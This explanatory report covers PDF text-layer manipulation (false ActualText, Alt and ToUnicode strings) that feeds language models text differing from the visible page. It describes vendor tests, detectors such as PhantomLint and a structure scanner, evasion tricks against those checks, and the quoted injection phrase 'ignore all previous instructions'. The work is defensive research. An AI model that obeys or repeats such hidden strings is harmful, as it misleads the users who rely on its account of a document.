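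A model may receive page images as well as extracted text, and the services don't reveal exactly what they pass on. When GPT-5.4 repeated a false string, it may have had only the text, or it may have had both versions and relied on the wrong one. The first problem would require a different pipeline, while the second might only require the model to compare the two versions.

Liu and Ming reported their findings to all seven vendors before submitting the paper. They don't treat the vendors' responses as confirmation of the problem, and they were still discussing it with the vendors when they published the October 2026 version.

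### The same vendor's web chat

A vendor's public web chat may process a PDF differently from its API. On Sonnet 4.6, 19 mechanisms worked through the web chat and 15 through the API. On Kimi K2.6, 14 worked through the web chat and 17 through the API. A company that tests a contract in the web chat therefore can't assume that its own software will receive the same text through the API.

The largest difference between the web chat and the API was on Gemini, where none of the 25 mechanisms worked in the web chat with one-page documents, although 12 worked through the API. Liu and Ming think the web chat was reading short PDFs from images of their pages, and an image of the contract shows 30 days regardless of what the ActualText contains.

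The next tests used longer versions of the document. At 40 and 80 pages, still nothing worked. At 120 pages, with the manipulated page at the end, 21 mechanisms worked and all three semantic overrides succeeded. The web chat had apparently switched to extracted text. The long document was also more vulnerable than a one-page document sent through the API, where at least one semantic override had failed, so the web chat and the API probably use different extractors.

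A user could therefore get different answers about the same payment clause from a one-page contract and a 120-page contract in the same chat window. The user would have no obvious reason to suspect this, particularly after checking the chat's answers on a few short files. In the test, the switch occurred somewhere between 80 and 120 pages, and Google could move it at any time.

The steps that a web chat chooses to display may not show which text the model used. In one Kimi session, the chat showed that it had run PyPDF2, an older version of pypdf, but its final answer didn't match PyPDF2's output. Someone who knows that pypdf ignores ActualText could have drawn the wrong conclusion from that display.

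### Models on a personal computer

The extractors in Ollama and LM Studio ignore ActualText, so a model given the payment contract would receive "30 days". Liu and Ming judged both programs by the text each passed to its model, so their results reflect the extractor's behaviour and not the abilities of the small models that run on an ordinary computer.

Sixteen of the other mechanisms got false text through Ollama and 17 through LM Studio, about as many as on the commercial APIs, so running a model locally does not explain the difference. In three further cases, LM Studio stopped responding before producing any usable text.

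### Whether models obey an instruction in ActualText

Liu and Ming's results don't show whether a model would obey an instruction in a substitute string. Their strings were ordinary claims and their prompts were ordinary requests, so a model could repeat a false claim without obeying anything. Wermelinger's slide contains an instruction, but no model was involved.

Research on other kinds of hidden text suggests that some language models would obey instructions placed in ActualText. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) cites studies of academic reviewing in which hidden instructions changed language models' scores, decisions or comments. A model that receives only extracted text usually can't tell whether an instruction was in ActualText or in white type, so there is no obvious reason why it would obey one and not the other.

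Thienpreecha and Subramanian's own benchmark, published in July 2026, doesn't settle the matter either. It contains 9,774 PDFs with hidden instructions, some meant to extract confidential data, misuse the model's tools or steer a summary. It measures whether software can detect these files, not what a model does after reading them. The instructions are invisible, tiny, pale or off the page, and the program that inserts them adds nothing to the structure tree.

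*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a small experiment from November 2026 that tested AI assistants. Howard made two versions of an algebra quiz that looked identical on the page, with five questions and an optional challenge. In one version, the PDF's text layer also contained a sixth problem, a question about the AI system's provider and version, a request involving a cryptographic signature and an instruction based on the film *The Shining*. Howard asked Claude (Anthropic) and Codex (OpenAI) to prepare a complete answer sheet for each version.

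Both assistants solved the sixth problem correctly. Neither visibly answered the question about its identity, carried out the signing request or reproduced the phrase from the film. Neither added a sixth problem when given the ordinary version of the quiz.

Claude's answer sheet stated that the extra problem was in the text layer but not on the printed page, and was included for completeness. Codex described the notes addressed to AI systems as document content and declined to treat them as instructions, but still solved the problem.

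Howard ran each version only once on each assistant and didn't control how they processed the PDFs. The description of the text layer also isn't specific to ActualText. Still, the result fits the difference between the number 90 and a command to report it. Both assistants resisted text that was recognisably a command from outside the task, but text that looked like part of the quiz changed their work.

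The warning in Claude's answer sheet is encouraging, since a bookkeeper who read a similar note would know to check the contract. But an extra quiz problem is easier to notice than a changed number. The visible quiz page ended at question five, whereas "90" fits into the payment sentence where "30" was. An assistant would have to compare the two versions of that sentence to find the conflict.

### Alternate text and other untested cases

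None of Liu and Ming's 25 mechanisms uses a false Alt string, so their results don't show how a service would handle the sales chart whose description gives a rise of 18 percent instead of 5. ActualText results can't replace a test of false Alt strings, because Alt often doesn't reach the model. When it does, a label marking it as a description could lead the model to rely on it less than the main text, or more if the picture is missing.

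The tests of the services, like those of the extractors, also covered ActualText only on marked-content sequences, not on elements of the structure tree.

Removal is untested for a different reason. Liu and Ming scored a summary by looking for terms that appeared in the extracted text but not on the page. If a string only deletes a sentence about late fees, the extracted text contains no such terms, so a summary that leaves out the fees would not count as a success. To measure omissions, a study would need to list the facts a good summary must contain and compare the results with summaries of the unaltered page.

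The documents were also short, and the services received each one directly. Many business systems instead split large document collections into passages and search for those relevant to a question. Liu and Ming note that this can split a false string or leave its passage out of the results. This might affect long replacements more than short ones. Changing "30" to "90" leaves the rest of the payment sentence intact, so a search for payment terms should still find it.

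A proper test of Alt would need to compare a false description with a truthful one of the same figure. Liu and Ming could simply remove the manipulation for their control, because a model has no good reason to report words that contradict the visible text. But Alt is supposed to supply words that aren't on the page, so a model that repeats "two herons standing in a flooded field" is using the string as intended. The test would also have to be run with and without the picture to find out whether the model checks the description against it.

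## How mismatched strings can be detected

Software that screens PDFs for a language model usually looks for text people can't see, such as white letters, tiny type or text beyond the edge of the page. A false ActualText string passes these checks because it isn't a text object on the page. In the contract that shows "30 days" but gives software "90 days", the 30 is ordinary visible type and the 90 is stored as a property of the marked-content sequence around it.

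To detect a mismatch, software has to compare the string with either the text decoded from the glyphs or an image of the page. It takes less work to flag every file whose structure makes a mismatch likely and leave the comparison for later.

### Filters and classifiers for hidden text

The converter OpenDataLoader filters hidden text by default. In the post *Stopping Hidden Threats*, Julia writes that the filters strip or flag content invisible to people, so that AI agents see only what real readers would. The option `--content-safety-off` disables the filters, and Julia recommends it only for fully trusted documents.

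Liu and Ming found that the default filters fall well short of that description, stopping only three of 11 ways to hide text: type of near-zero size, text squashed to zero height, and text in a hidden layer. The other eight, including white, transparent and off-page text, got through, as did the false ToUnicode map.

The false ActualText strings were probably kept out because OpenDataLoader seems to ignore ActualText by default, not because of its filters. It may read those strings when a developer turns on the option to use the structure tree. OpenDataLoader is also meant to preserve "intentional accessibility text" when it handles invisible text. Such an exemption could preserve false strings along with honest ones, because nothing in the format distinguishes them.

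Other filters have similar gaps. The PDF-Prompt-Injection-Toolkit, an open-source project for testing attacks and defences, includes a scanner that flagged six of Liu and Ming's 25 mechanisms, and all six hide text. Kimi's service removed most standalone hidden paragraphs but often let through a short hidden suffix right after a visible code. ActualText can also make small changes, even to a single character.

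Trained classifiers can find hidden text more reliably than fixed rules. The full CrackedPDFs benchmark contains 29,322 synthetic one-page PDFs made from 4,983 base documents. Thienpreecha and Subramanian paired files containing hidden instructions with harmless variants of the same base document, so that a detector couldn't succeed by recognising a template. Their best detector combines the extracted text with features of the drawing instructions, such as text positions, colours and font sizes. In the main test, it found 971 of 973 files with hidden instructions and wrongly flagged 78 of the 1,946 others. Meta's PromptGuard classifier, which received only the extracted text, found about a quarter of the files with hidden instructions.

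These results don't carry over to ActualText. The hidden commands in the benchmark are extra text in the content stream, not in the structure tree, so the detector can learn from odd coordinates, invisible rendering and tiny fonts. A false ActualText string doesn't need any of these. The detector's text features might recognise a command in ActualText if the extractor passes the string on, but a string like "90 days" contains no command.

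The detector also had trouble with some forms of hidden text that Thienpreecha and Subramanian left out of its training. For instructions hidden as acrostics, it scored the altered file higher than its harmless partner in only 42 percent of pairs, which is worse than guessing.

### Comparing the string with the decoded text

Software can check ActualText directly by comparing each string with the text that the extractor would have output without it. The software finds every sequence or structure element that has a string, decodes the glyphs it covers, and measures the difference. It should ignore differences in spacing and invisible characters, or it would flag the zero-width spaces in the research paper discussed on the MuPDF forum.

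Detecting a mismatch requires both the ActualText string and the decoded text it replaces. pdftotext discards the decoded text early, but a library documented on docs.rs has a separate field for the ActualText string in each block of text, beside the block's extracted text and coordinates. With PyMuPDF, a developer can extract a page's text twice, with and without the flag that ignores ActualText, and compare the results. This takes little computation because the software doesn't have to draw the page.

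A common measure of difference is the edit distance, *d*, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other. Dividing by the length of the longer string, *L*, gives a similarity between 0 and 1:

similarity = 1 − *d*/*L*

"30 days" and "90 days" are both seven characters long and differ in one, so their similarity is 1 − 1/7, or about 0.86. The table shows the same calculation for other examples from earlier sections.

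| On the page | Decoded text | ActualText | Is the string true? | *d* | *L* | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 30 days | 90 days | No | 1 | 7 | 0.86 |
| SAFE | SAFE | FRAUD | No | 4 | 5 | 0.20 |
| modern, in a scan | modem | modern | Yes | 2 | 6 | 0.67 |
| k-, in "Druk-ker" | k- | c | Yes | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| T, drawn as a picture | None | T | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0 |

No similarity threshold separates the true strings from the false ones. To catch "90 days", the software would have to flag everything at or below 0.86, which includes all three true strings. A threshold of 0.5 would miss "90 days" and still flag the German hyphen and the decorated initial.

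An attacker can also raise the similarity score by attaching the string to more text. Changing 30 to 90 gives a score of 0.50 if the string covers only the number, but 0.97 if it covers the whole sentence, "Payment is due within 30 days."

Checking what a string changes is more useful than measuring how much it changes. A rule could flag any string that alters a number, a date, a name or the word "not". It would catch the payment term and the OSHA document in which "82.35%" replaced "P1%". It would also flag some legitimate corrections, such as a string that gives "100" where the recognition software read "1O0", with a letter O. If a string covers no decoded text, as with the decorated initial, the software has nothing to compare it with and needs an image of the page.

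A more basic weakness is that the decoded text may itself be wrong, as it is in the scan of "modern".

An attacker can defeat a check that compares the ActualText with the decoded text. If the page shows "30 days", the attacker can give the 3 its own font, with a ToUnicode map that decodes it as a 9. The decoded text and the ActualText are then both "90 days", so the check finds no difference. The attacker wouldn't need the ActualText, because the map alone produces the false text.

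The comparison is of little use for Alt, because true and false descriptions alike differ from any text in the figure.

### Comparing extracted text with the rendered page

Software can detect mismatched strings by rendering the page as an image, running OCR on it, and comparing the result with the extracted text. Because the OCR uses only the image, this can reveal false text whether it came from ActualText, a font's character mapping, or a paragraph in white text.

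Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, built a detector for hidden prompts on this principle. In simplified form, it works as follows:

```
for each block of extracted text:
    suspicious = parts that resemble a known prompt
    if suspicious is not empty:
        seen = OCR of the area that the block occupies
        missing = words in the block that are not in seen
        report any overlap between suspicious and missing
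```

In the first step, a small language model compares each block with ten sample phrases, such as "ignore all previous instructions" and "give a positive review". PhantomLint runs OCR only if the model finds a close match, which saves time and avoids false alarms from ordinary OCR mistakes.

PhantomLint found the hidden prompt in all 26 test documents that Murray made and all 113 real documents he collected, most of them CVs and research papers. It flagged none of six documents whose prompts were visible. Among 3,257 papers accepted by the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, it raised three alarms (0.092 percent), all false. OCR failures caused them, two involving non-English characters and one involving very small type.

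Murray's tests didn't include ActualText. PhantomLint should still catch an instruction like the one in Wermelinger's job application if its wording is close enough to a sample phrase. PhantomLint gets its text from PyMuPDF, which outputs ActualText by default, and OCR of the same area would return the visible sentence about software design. But "Payment is due within 90 days" doesn't resemble any of the sample phrases, so PhantomLint wouldn't run OCR on it.

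A developer could drop the first step and check every block. The comparison would then find that "90" is missing from the picture, but it would not find every removal. When an empty string removes "30 days, not" from "30 days, not 90 days", every word of the extracted sentence is still on the page, so the list of missing words is empty. To catch this, the software also has to look for words in the picture that are absent from the extracted text.

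If the software compares a whole page at once, it can miss a false "90" because a true "90" appears in another clause. PhantomLint normally compares the smallest area it can, but on pages with clipping paths, which limit where drawing appears, it treats the whole page as one block.

Checking every block would also bring back the OCR mistakes that the first step avoids. If OCR reads 99 percent of words correctly, a page of 500 words has about five errors, and a 20-page contract has about 100. Many of these errors change one character, just as the false payment term does. Murray's low false-alarm rate therefore doesn't apply to a check of all the text. Checking only the areas that substitute strings cover would reduce the errors and the amount of processing.

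Some differences are not errors. DAISY Consortium's *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?* compares the text of a PDF with a transcription by Google's Gemini. Gemini had added page markers and Markdown formatting, and the two versions divided paragraphs at different points. A character-by-character comparison would have made the real errors hard to find among these differences, so the DAISY researchers aligned the versions first. When the versions disagreed, the researchers checked the printed page and found faults in the PDF's own text, so a disagreement is a sign of an error but doesn't establish which version is correct.

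OCR can also read text that people can't. Murray found that Tesseract recognised almost-white letters on a white background. An attacker could defeat the check by printing a faint "90" beside the visible "30", so that the false number also appears in the OCR output. PhantomLint blurs low-contrast areas before recognition to make such letters unreadable.

The main drawback of rendering pages and reading them with OCR is the time it takes. Liu and Ming rendered academic papers with Poppler and read them with Tesseract, which took more than 20 seconds per paper on average on a desktop computer. PhantomLint averaged 68 seconds per ICML paper on a 2021 laptop, even though it runs OCR only on suspicious blocks. Wermelinger rates rendering with OCR as very slow and very expensive.

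Wermelinger's slides also list a method that takes less computation, which is to draw the page and remove any content that has no visual effect. This works for text behind an image, but it can't distinguish a false ActualText string from a true one. Removing either leaves the drawn page unchanged, so a program that followed the rule strictly would delete every ActualText string.

OCR can check ActualText on a picture of a word, though it may misread a heavily decorated letter. Checking the description of a photograph instead requires a model that can interpret images.

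### Scanning for risky structures

Liu and Ming also built a scanner that looks for the structures behind their 25 mechanisms without drawing the page. It reads the file's objects, drawing instructions, marked-content properties, layers and font data. It doesn't search for particular words, so it can flag a false payment term as easily as a command. Each rule flagged the test file for its mechanism. But Liu and Ming designed the rules for those files, so the result is weak evidence of how many unfamiliar attacks the scanner would miss.

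The scanner averaged less than 0.3 seconds per academic paper, so scanning all 4,722 papers in Liu and Ming's collection would take under 24 minutes. Rendering them and running OCR would take more than 26 hours on the same computer.

Liu and Ming ran the scanner on these papers, which came from recent security and AI conferences, and on 5,000 PDFs from the web. They treated both collections as harmless. The table shows the share of files that the scanner flagged for each family of mechanisms.

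| Family | Web PDFs | Academic papers |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic overrides (ActualText and false ToUnicode maps) | 0.46% | 0.02% |
| Hidden text | 0.48% | 0.11% |
| Reading order | 1.53% | 3.08% |
| Font decoding | 0.24% | 6.81% |

Semantic-override flags appeared on 23 web PDFs and one paper. Font-decoding flags were much more common among the papers, at about 320. Liu and Ming inspected 30 of these at random and found all harmless. Most came from the TeX typesetting system, which often embeds a type of font with no ToUnicode map. Liu and Ming don't report a similar inspection of the semantic-override flags.

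They also don't separate ActualText from false ToUnicode maps in the results or say what triggers the ActualText rule, so the 0.46 percent is hard to apply elsewhere. If the rule flags every ActualText string, very few of the web PDFs contained one, and the rate could be far higher in an office that receives Arabic or Hindi documents from LibreOffice. If the rule compares the string with the decoded text, it may miss small changes, such as 30 changed to 90. A developer can check which applies by running the scanner on a few ordinary files with accurate ActualText strings and on a copy with one digit changed.

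The scanner's coverage of Alt strings and of ActualText on structure elements is also uncertain, because the test files include neither.

The committee that reviewed the paper for the 2027 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy was also concerned that users can't make the scanner's rules stricter or more lenient, and that a flagged file may be safe to give to a language model. Liu and Ming accept that a flag alone isn't enough reason to block a file. They recommend using the scanner to choose which files need a comparison between the page and its extracted text.

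### How many flags would be true

Even a low false-alarm rate produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose one PDF in 10,000 has a malicious ActualText string or font map, and the scanner catches every one. If it also flags 0.46 percent of harmless files, as it did with the web PDFs, then 10,000 files produce one true flag and about 46 false ones:

1 / (1 + 0.0046 × 9,999) ≈ 0.021

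If one file in 10,000 is malicious, only about 2 percent of the flags are correct. The one-in-10,000 figure is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If one file in 100 were malicious, as might happen with job applications, about 69 percent of the flags would be correct. The false-alarm rate matters just as much. If that rate were 0.02 percent, as found among academic papers, about a third of the flags would be correct even with one malicious file in 10,000, but the 0.02 percent figure is based on a single flagged paper.

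In the CrackedPDFs detector's main test, 93 percent of the files it flagged contained hidden instructions, but a third of all the test files were malicious. It also flagged 78 of the 1,946 harmless files, a false alarm rate of 4 percent. If only one file in 10,000 were malicious, that rate would produce about 400 false alarms for each malicious file it detected.

Even if few of a scanner's flags are correct, it can save a great deal of time when a slower check follows it. At the speeds Liu and Ming measured, scanning 10,000 files takes up to 50 minutes, and rendering the 47 flagged files and running OCR on them takes about 16 minutes more. Rendering all 10,000 files and running OCR on them would take about 56 hours.

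## Serving disabled readers without trusting the strings blindly

After software finds a mismatch, a pipeline's builder still has to decide what the model receives, and also needs a rule for the far larger number of strings that nobody has checked. The pipeline can use every string, ignore every string, read only an image of the page, use only short typographic replacements, or give the model both versions with labels.

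The choice affects people differently. Suppose three bookkeepers receive the contract whose page shows "30 days" and whose ActualText gives "90". One is sighted and asks an assistant about the contract. The second is blind and reads it with a screen reader. The third is also blind and uses both a screen reader and an assistant.

### Readers who can't check the page

A false string deceives blind readers as well as language models. According to a11ybot's *PDF Image Alternatives*, ActualText replaces what a screen reader speaks, so both blind bookkeepers would hear "90 days" and could not see the 30 on the page.

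Some people falsify strings to catch AI use, without considering who else relies on them. The University of Oregon's *AI Countermeasures and Accessibility*, a guide for instructors, describes "alt text poisoning", in which a teacher gives a graph or portrait a false description and checks whether it turns up in a student's answer. A student with a screen reader gets only the false description and has no way to know that it is wrong. A model that receives the picture itself may notice the error, so this method could wrongly implicate a blind student while failing to detect chatbot use.

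The guide makes a similar objection to white or tiny text. Screen readers don't announce colour or size by default, and some students use display settings that override both, so the hidden line becomes ordinary text to them. Offering a clean copy on request doesn't solve the problem, because students would have to disclose a disability, and some need a screen reader unexpectedly, even during a quiz. On a podcast hosted by McKinlay and Gouett, Adam Pacton also argues that screen readers expose hidden prompts, which confuses the students who depend on the software. Both sources discuss coursework rather than ActualText in contracts, and neither is a first-hand account by a blind reader.

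In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer describes reviewing papers for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, whose organisers had hidden instructions in the papers to catch reviewers who used chatbots. Auer sometimes converts PDFs to Word for other reasons, and doing so made some of the instructions visible. He assumed the paper's authors had planted them and initially rejected the paper, but withdrew the objection after finding hidden prompts in a second one.

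Nihar Shah, who ran a similar scheme for another conference, told The Transmitter that it identified hundreds of reviewers who broke the rules on AI. But Auer's mistake shows that people who plant hidden text can't control who reads it.

### Five policies and three readers

The table shows what a model would receive under each policy for three examples from earlier sections. The entries follow from the policies' definitions, not from a test.

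| Policy | Contract: page "30", ActualText "90" | Scan: page "modern", hidden text "modem", ActualText "modern" | Photograph of herons with a true Alt string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honour every string | 90 | modern | The description |
| Ignore every string | 30 | modem | No description |
| Read only the rendered page | 30 | modern, if the software reads it correctly | The picture |
| Honour short typographic replacements | 30 or 90, depending on the rule | modem or modern, depending on the rule | No description |
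| Pass both versions with labels | 30 and 90 | Both words | The picture and the description |

MuPDF and PDFium use ActualText by default because their maintainers follow the standard and want to keep honest corrections. A pipeline that does the same gives the sighted bookkeeper better text from difficult fonts, but on this contract it also gives a wrong payment term, which the bookkeeper could correct by looking at the page. The bookkeeper who uses only a screen reader hears "90 days" whatever the pipeline does. The blind bookkeeper who asks the assistant is in the worst position, because the assistant's answer matches the screen reader's and seems to confirm it, even though both come from the same string.

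If the pipeline ignores every string, both people who ask the assistant get the right payment term, but they lose the correction in the scan and the description of the photograph. The blind bookkeeper hears 90 from the screen reader and gets 30 from the assistant, with no explanation for the difference. Accurate strings would cause similar differences. For example, the screen reader would describe two herons, while the assistant would have no description of them. Someone who has met many harmless differences has little reason to worry about the one in the contract.

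A pipeline can ignore the strings without deleting them by rendering a temporary copy for the model and leaving the original file alone. If a company instead strips the strings from its stored files, or replaces each page with a picture, it takes the text away from everyone who uses a screen reader. MIT Sloan's *If AI Can't Read Your Syllabus, Neither Can Your Students* (2025) shows a syllabus as text and as a screenshot. They look almost identical, but nobody can search or copy the text in the screenshot, and a screen reader can't read it. Writing about redaction, Wermelinger compares a rendered copy to a page that someone has printed, censored by hand and scanned. It "feels" safe, but it loses links, bookmarks and selectable text, although OCR can restore the selectable text.

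Under the third policy, the model works from the same visible page as the sighted bookkeeper. Liu and Ming consider this the strongest defence against false text, provided the pipeline uses it for documents of every length. The policy also gives the blind bookkeeper an independent reading of the page, which the screen reader can't provide.

The drawback is that the model has to describe every picture itself. It can probably recognise two herons, but it may fail to identify the person in a portrait or the detail the author considered important. The American Foundation for the Blind warns that AI-written alternate text can create a "false sense of completeness", and that companies may give users no way to flag a faulty description. That warning concerns text published with images, but a blind person has just as little ability to check a description improvised by an assistant.

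Length is a poor test of whether to trust an ActualText string. Honouring only short replacements would cover ligatures and soft hyphens, which need only a few characters, but it would also allow a change from "30" to "90". One of Liu and Ming's two ActualText files replaced the text one character at a time, so every string in it would pass a length limit.

A stricter rule could compare each string with the decoded text. It would accept "ffi" where the font's map gives the single Unicode character for that ligature, and reject any string that changed a digit, which would keep the 90 out. It would also reject the "c" that restores "Drucker" and many of the word-length strings that XeTeX writes for Hindi. An exception for glyphs with no Unicode mapping would preserve some legitimate strings, but an attacker could then leave the mapping out. Sighted people reading English would lose little under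 the strict rule, but people who ask an assistant about a Hindi document, blind or sighted, could get garbled text even where a screen reader speaks the correct words.

The last policy gives the model both versions:

```
Text on the page: Payment is due within 30 days.
ActualText attached to "30": 90
```

The assistant can now warn the sighted bookkeeper about the conflict and tell the blind bookkeeper that the page shows 30 although the screen reader will say 90. The other policies don't give the assistant enough information to explain the disagreement. The bookkeeper who uses only a screen reader still hears 90 unless somebody passes on the warning or corrects the file.

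The line labelled "Text on the page" must come from an image of the page, because a false ToUnicode map could otherwise put "90" there. A Hindi document with a string on every word would produce two copies of its text, so the pipeline should show only differences that could matter. Labels don't stop a model from obeying a command in the string. Liu and Ming did not test labelled pairs, so it is unclear whether models would use them well.

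### The case for using tags

The PDF Association's *FAQ* on AI and PDF argues that AI systems should take in everything a PDF contains, including its tags, annotations and metadata. Its best examples involve meaning that plain text loses. A strikethrough is only a drawn line unless the tags record what it means, so an extractor may present a deleted clause as part of the contract. When a table continues over several pages with repeated headers, software that guesses its structure from the layout may attach a value to the wrong column. The author's tags can record both the deletion and the table's structure, so software doesn't have to guess.

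The PDF Association also prefers extracted text to OCR for documents that began as digital files. It notes that OCR makes mistakes and misses text outside the visible page, and that ActualText can supply the words in logos and decorated initials. This is good advice for most documents, but applied to the contract, it would settle the conflict in favour of 90.

In *What does "PDF" stand for?* (2026), the PDF Association plays down hidden text in small white type because, it says, language models can easily detect and therefore defeat it. Its example is the Connecticut court filing, where ChatGPT reported that it had noticed the hidden instructions and ignored them. A false payment term is much harder for a model to notice than instructions like these.

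Many PDFs have no tags, and Hancom, the software company behind OpenDataLoader, wants to add them automatically. Its open-source engine uses AI to produce tags that follow the PDF Association's specifications. Hancom is also developing full PDF/UA output for a paid product. The PDF Association reports that Hancom is improving its quality checks with Dual Lab, the team behind the open-source validator veraPDF. If this works well, the same tags could help a screen-reader user move through a document and help a model find the right table cell. That is a considerable advantage over a pipeline that works out the structure and then discards it after use.

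Automatic tagging weakens one argument for tags. OpenDataLoader advertises its option for reading a PDF's structure as giving the layout the author intended, with "no guessing". This is plausible when the author or the author's word processor wrote the tags. When an AI model added them later, the tags are themselves guesses, and the next program may treat them as the author's decisions.

### Whether validation can show that a string is true

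As with the Matterhorn Protocol's tests for figures, validation can't establish that a string is true. The PDF Association's *Matterhorn Protocol checks* lists the protocol's other automatic tests, including whether each character code maps to Unicode and whether an ActualText string has an identifiable language. A person has to judge whether the language is appropriate and whether text from OCR contains significant errors. For PDF/UA-2, Level Access' *PDF testing rules* include a check that ActualText contains no private-use characters.

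If the document declares its language, the false string "90" and the correct string "30" would both pass these automatic tests.

The PDF Association recommends that AI systems use a file's PDF/UA claim when they interpret its structure. This claim is a metadata entry, so anyone who can write a false string can also add the claim. A pipeline that trusted strings more when the claim was present would be easier to attack.

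The association also suggests checking digital signatures. A valid signature can identify the signer and help show that nobody has changed the file since. Checking it could therefore help the bookkeeper detect a 90 that a third party added after signing. If the sender signed a contract that already contained both values, the signature would be valid for both, but the bookkeeper would at least know whom to ask.

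### The case for an enforced boundary

Liu and Ming would make the pipeline responsible for making sure the text matches the page. Fixing one extractor closes some gaps, but another extractor that follows the standard can reopen them. The pipeline is the last place where software can compare the two versions before the model answers.

Liu and Ming call the rule a "boundary contract". The extracted text could differ from the visible text, but the pipeline would decide which differences are legitimate and block changes that nobody has audited. The rule wouldn't depend on recognising an attacker's wording, and it would also apply to honest mistakes such as an outdated chart description. They propose the comparison as a longer-term direction and haven't built it.

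*When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) describes Prism, a working defence for Office files. Prism works out from a file's markup what Office would display and passes only that text to the model. In one example, a spreadsheet's total is stored as 1,000,000 but appears as $1,000 because of its number format, and common extractors give the model the stored number. Reading the markup takes Prism about half a millisecond per document, and it sends cases that the markup can't settle to a slower check that renders the file.

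Confirming the text would be harder in a PDF than in an Office file. Office markup records the characters and the rules for displaying them, but a PDF font can draw any shape for any code, so software has to render the page to check which characters appear.

Both proposals also start from what a sighted person sees. Li defines the human view as what an Office application displays by default, and Liu and Ming compare the extracted text with the claims visible on the page. Suppose a portrait's Alt string gives the sitter's name, which isn't printed anywhere. Software that strictly limited the text to what is visible would remove the name as an addition, although it may be what a blind reader wants to know.

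A fairer rule would hold ActualText and Alt to different standards. ActualText replaces words, so it should match what the page shows, apart from differences such as soft hyphens and spacing. Alt describes a picture, so it may add information but must not contradict it. Naming the person in a portrait would be acceptable, but "sales rose 18 percent" would not be if the chart shows a rise of 5 percent. The pipeline should also tell the user when it blocks a string. Otherwise, a blind user won't know why the assistant and the screen reader disagree.

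The two positions can be combined, because software can use tags to locate a passage without taking its words from them. A pipeline could use the headings to find the payment clause and then read the number from an image of that page. OneOffTech used outlines and tags in this way on very long documents, but warned that an outline contains whatever the author typed and can differ from the body text. False tags could still lead the pipeline past the clause, so it should also search the full text.

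### Choosing a policy

The table lists choices for a pipeline builder based on these arguments. Advice marked "Reasoning" follows from how the strings work but has not been tested directly.

| Situation | What to do | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A decision depends on a few values, as with a contract or invoice | Read those values from the rendered page, and add any conflicting string with a label | Liu and Ming's tests of Gemini's web chat at up to 80 pages; the labels are reasoning |
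| A large collection needs to be searchable | Honour ActualText, scan every file, and compare flagged pages with their images | Liu and Ming's scanner tests; the combination is reasoning |
| The text is in Hindi or another script that often needs ActualText | Honour the strings, and check important passages with OCR that supports the script | Kew's 2016 test; the check is reasoning |
| A figure has an Alt string | Pass the picture and the string together, labelled as the author's description | Reasoning |
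| The page and a string conflict | Have the assistant report both readings, and mention that a screen reader may speak the string | Reasoning |
| People will open the stored file | Leave its honest strings in place, and ask the author to correct false ones | Reasoning |
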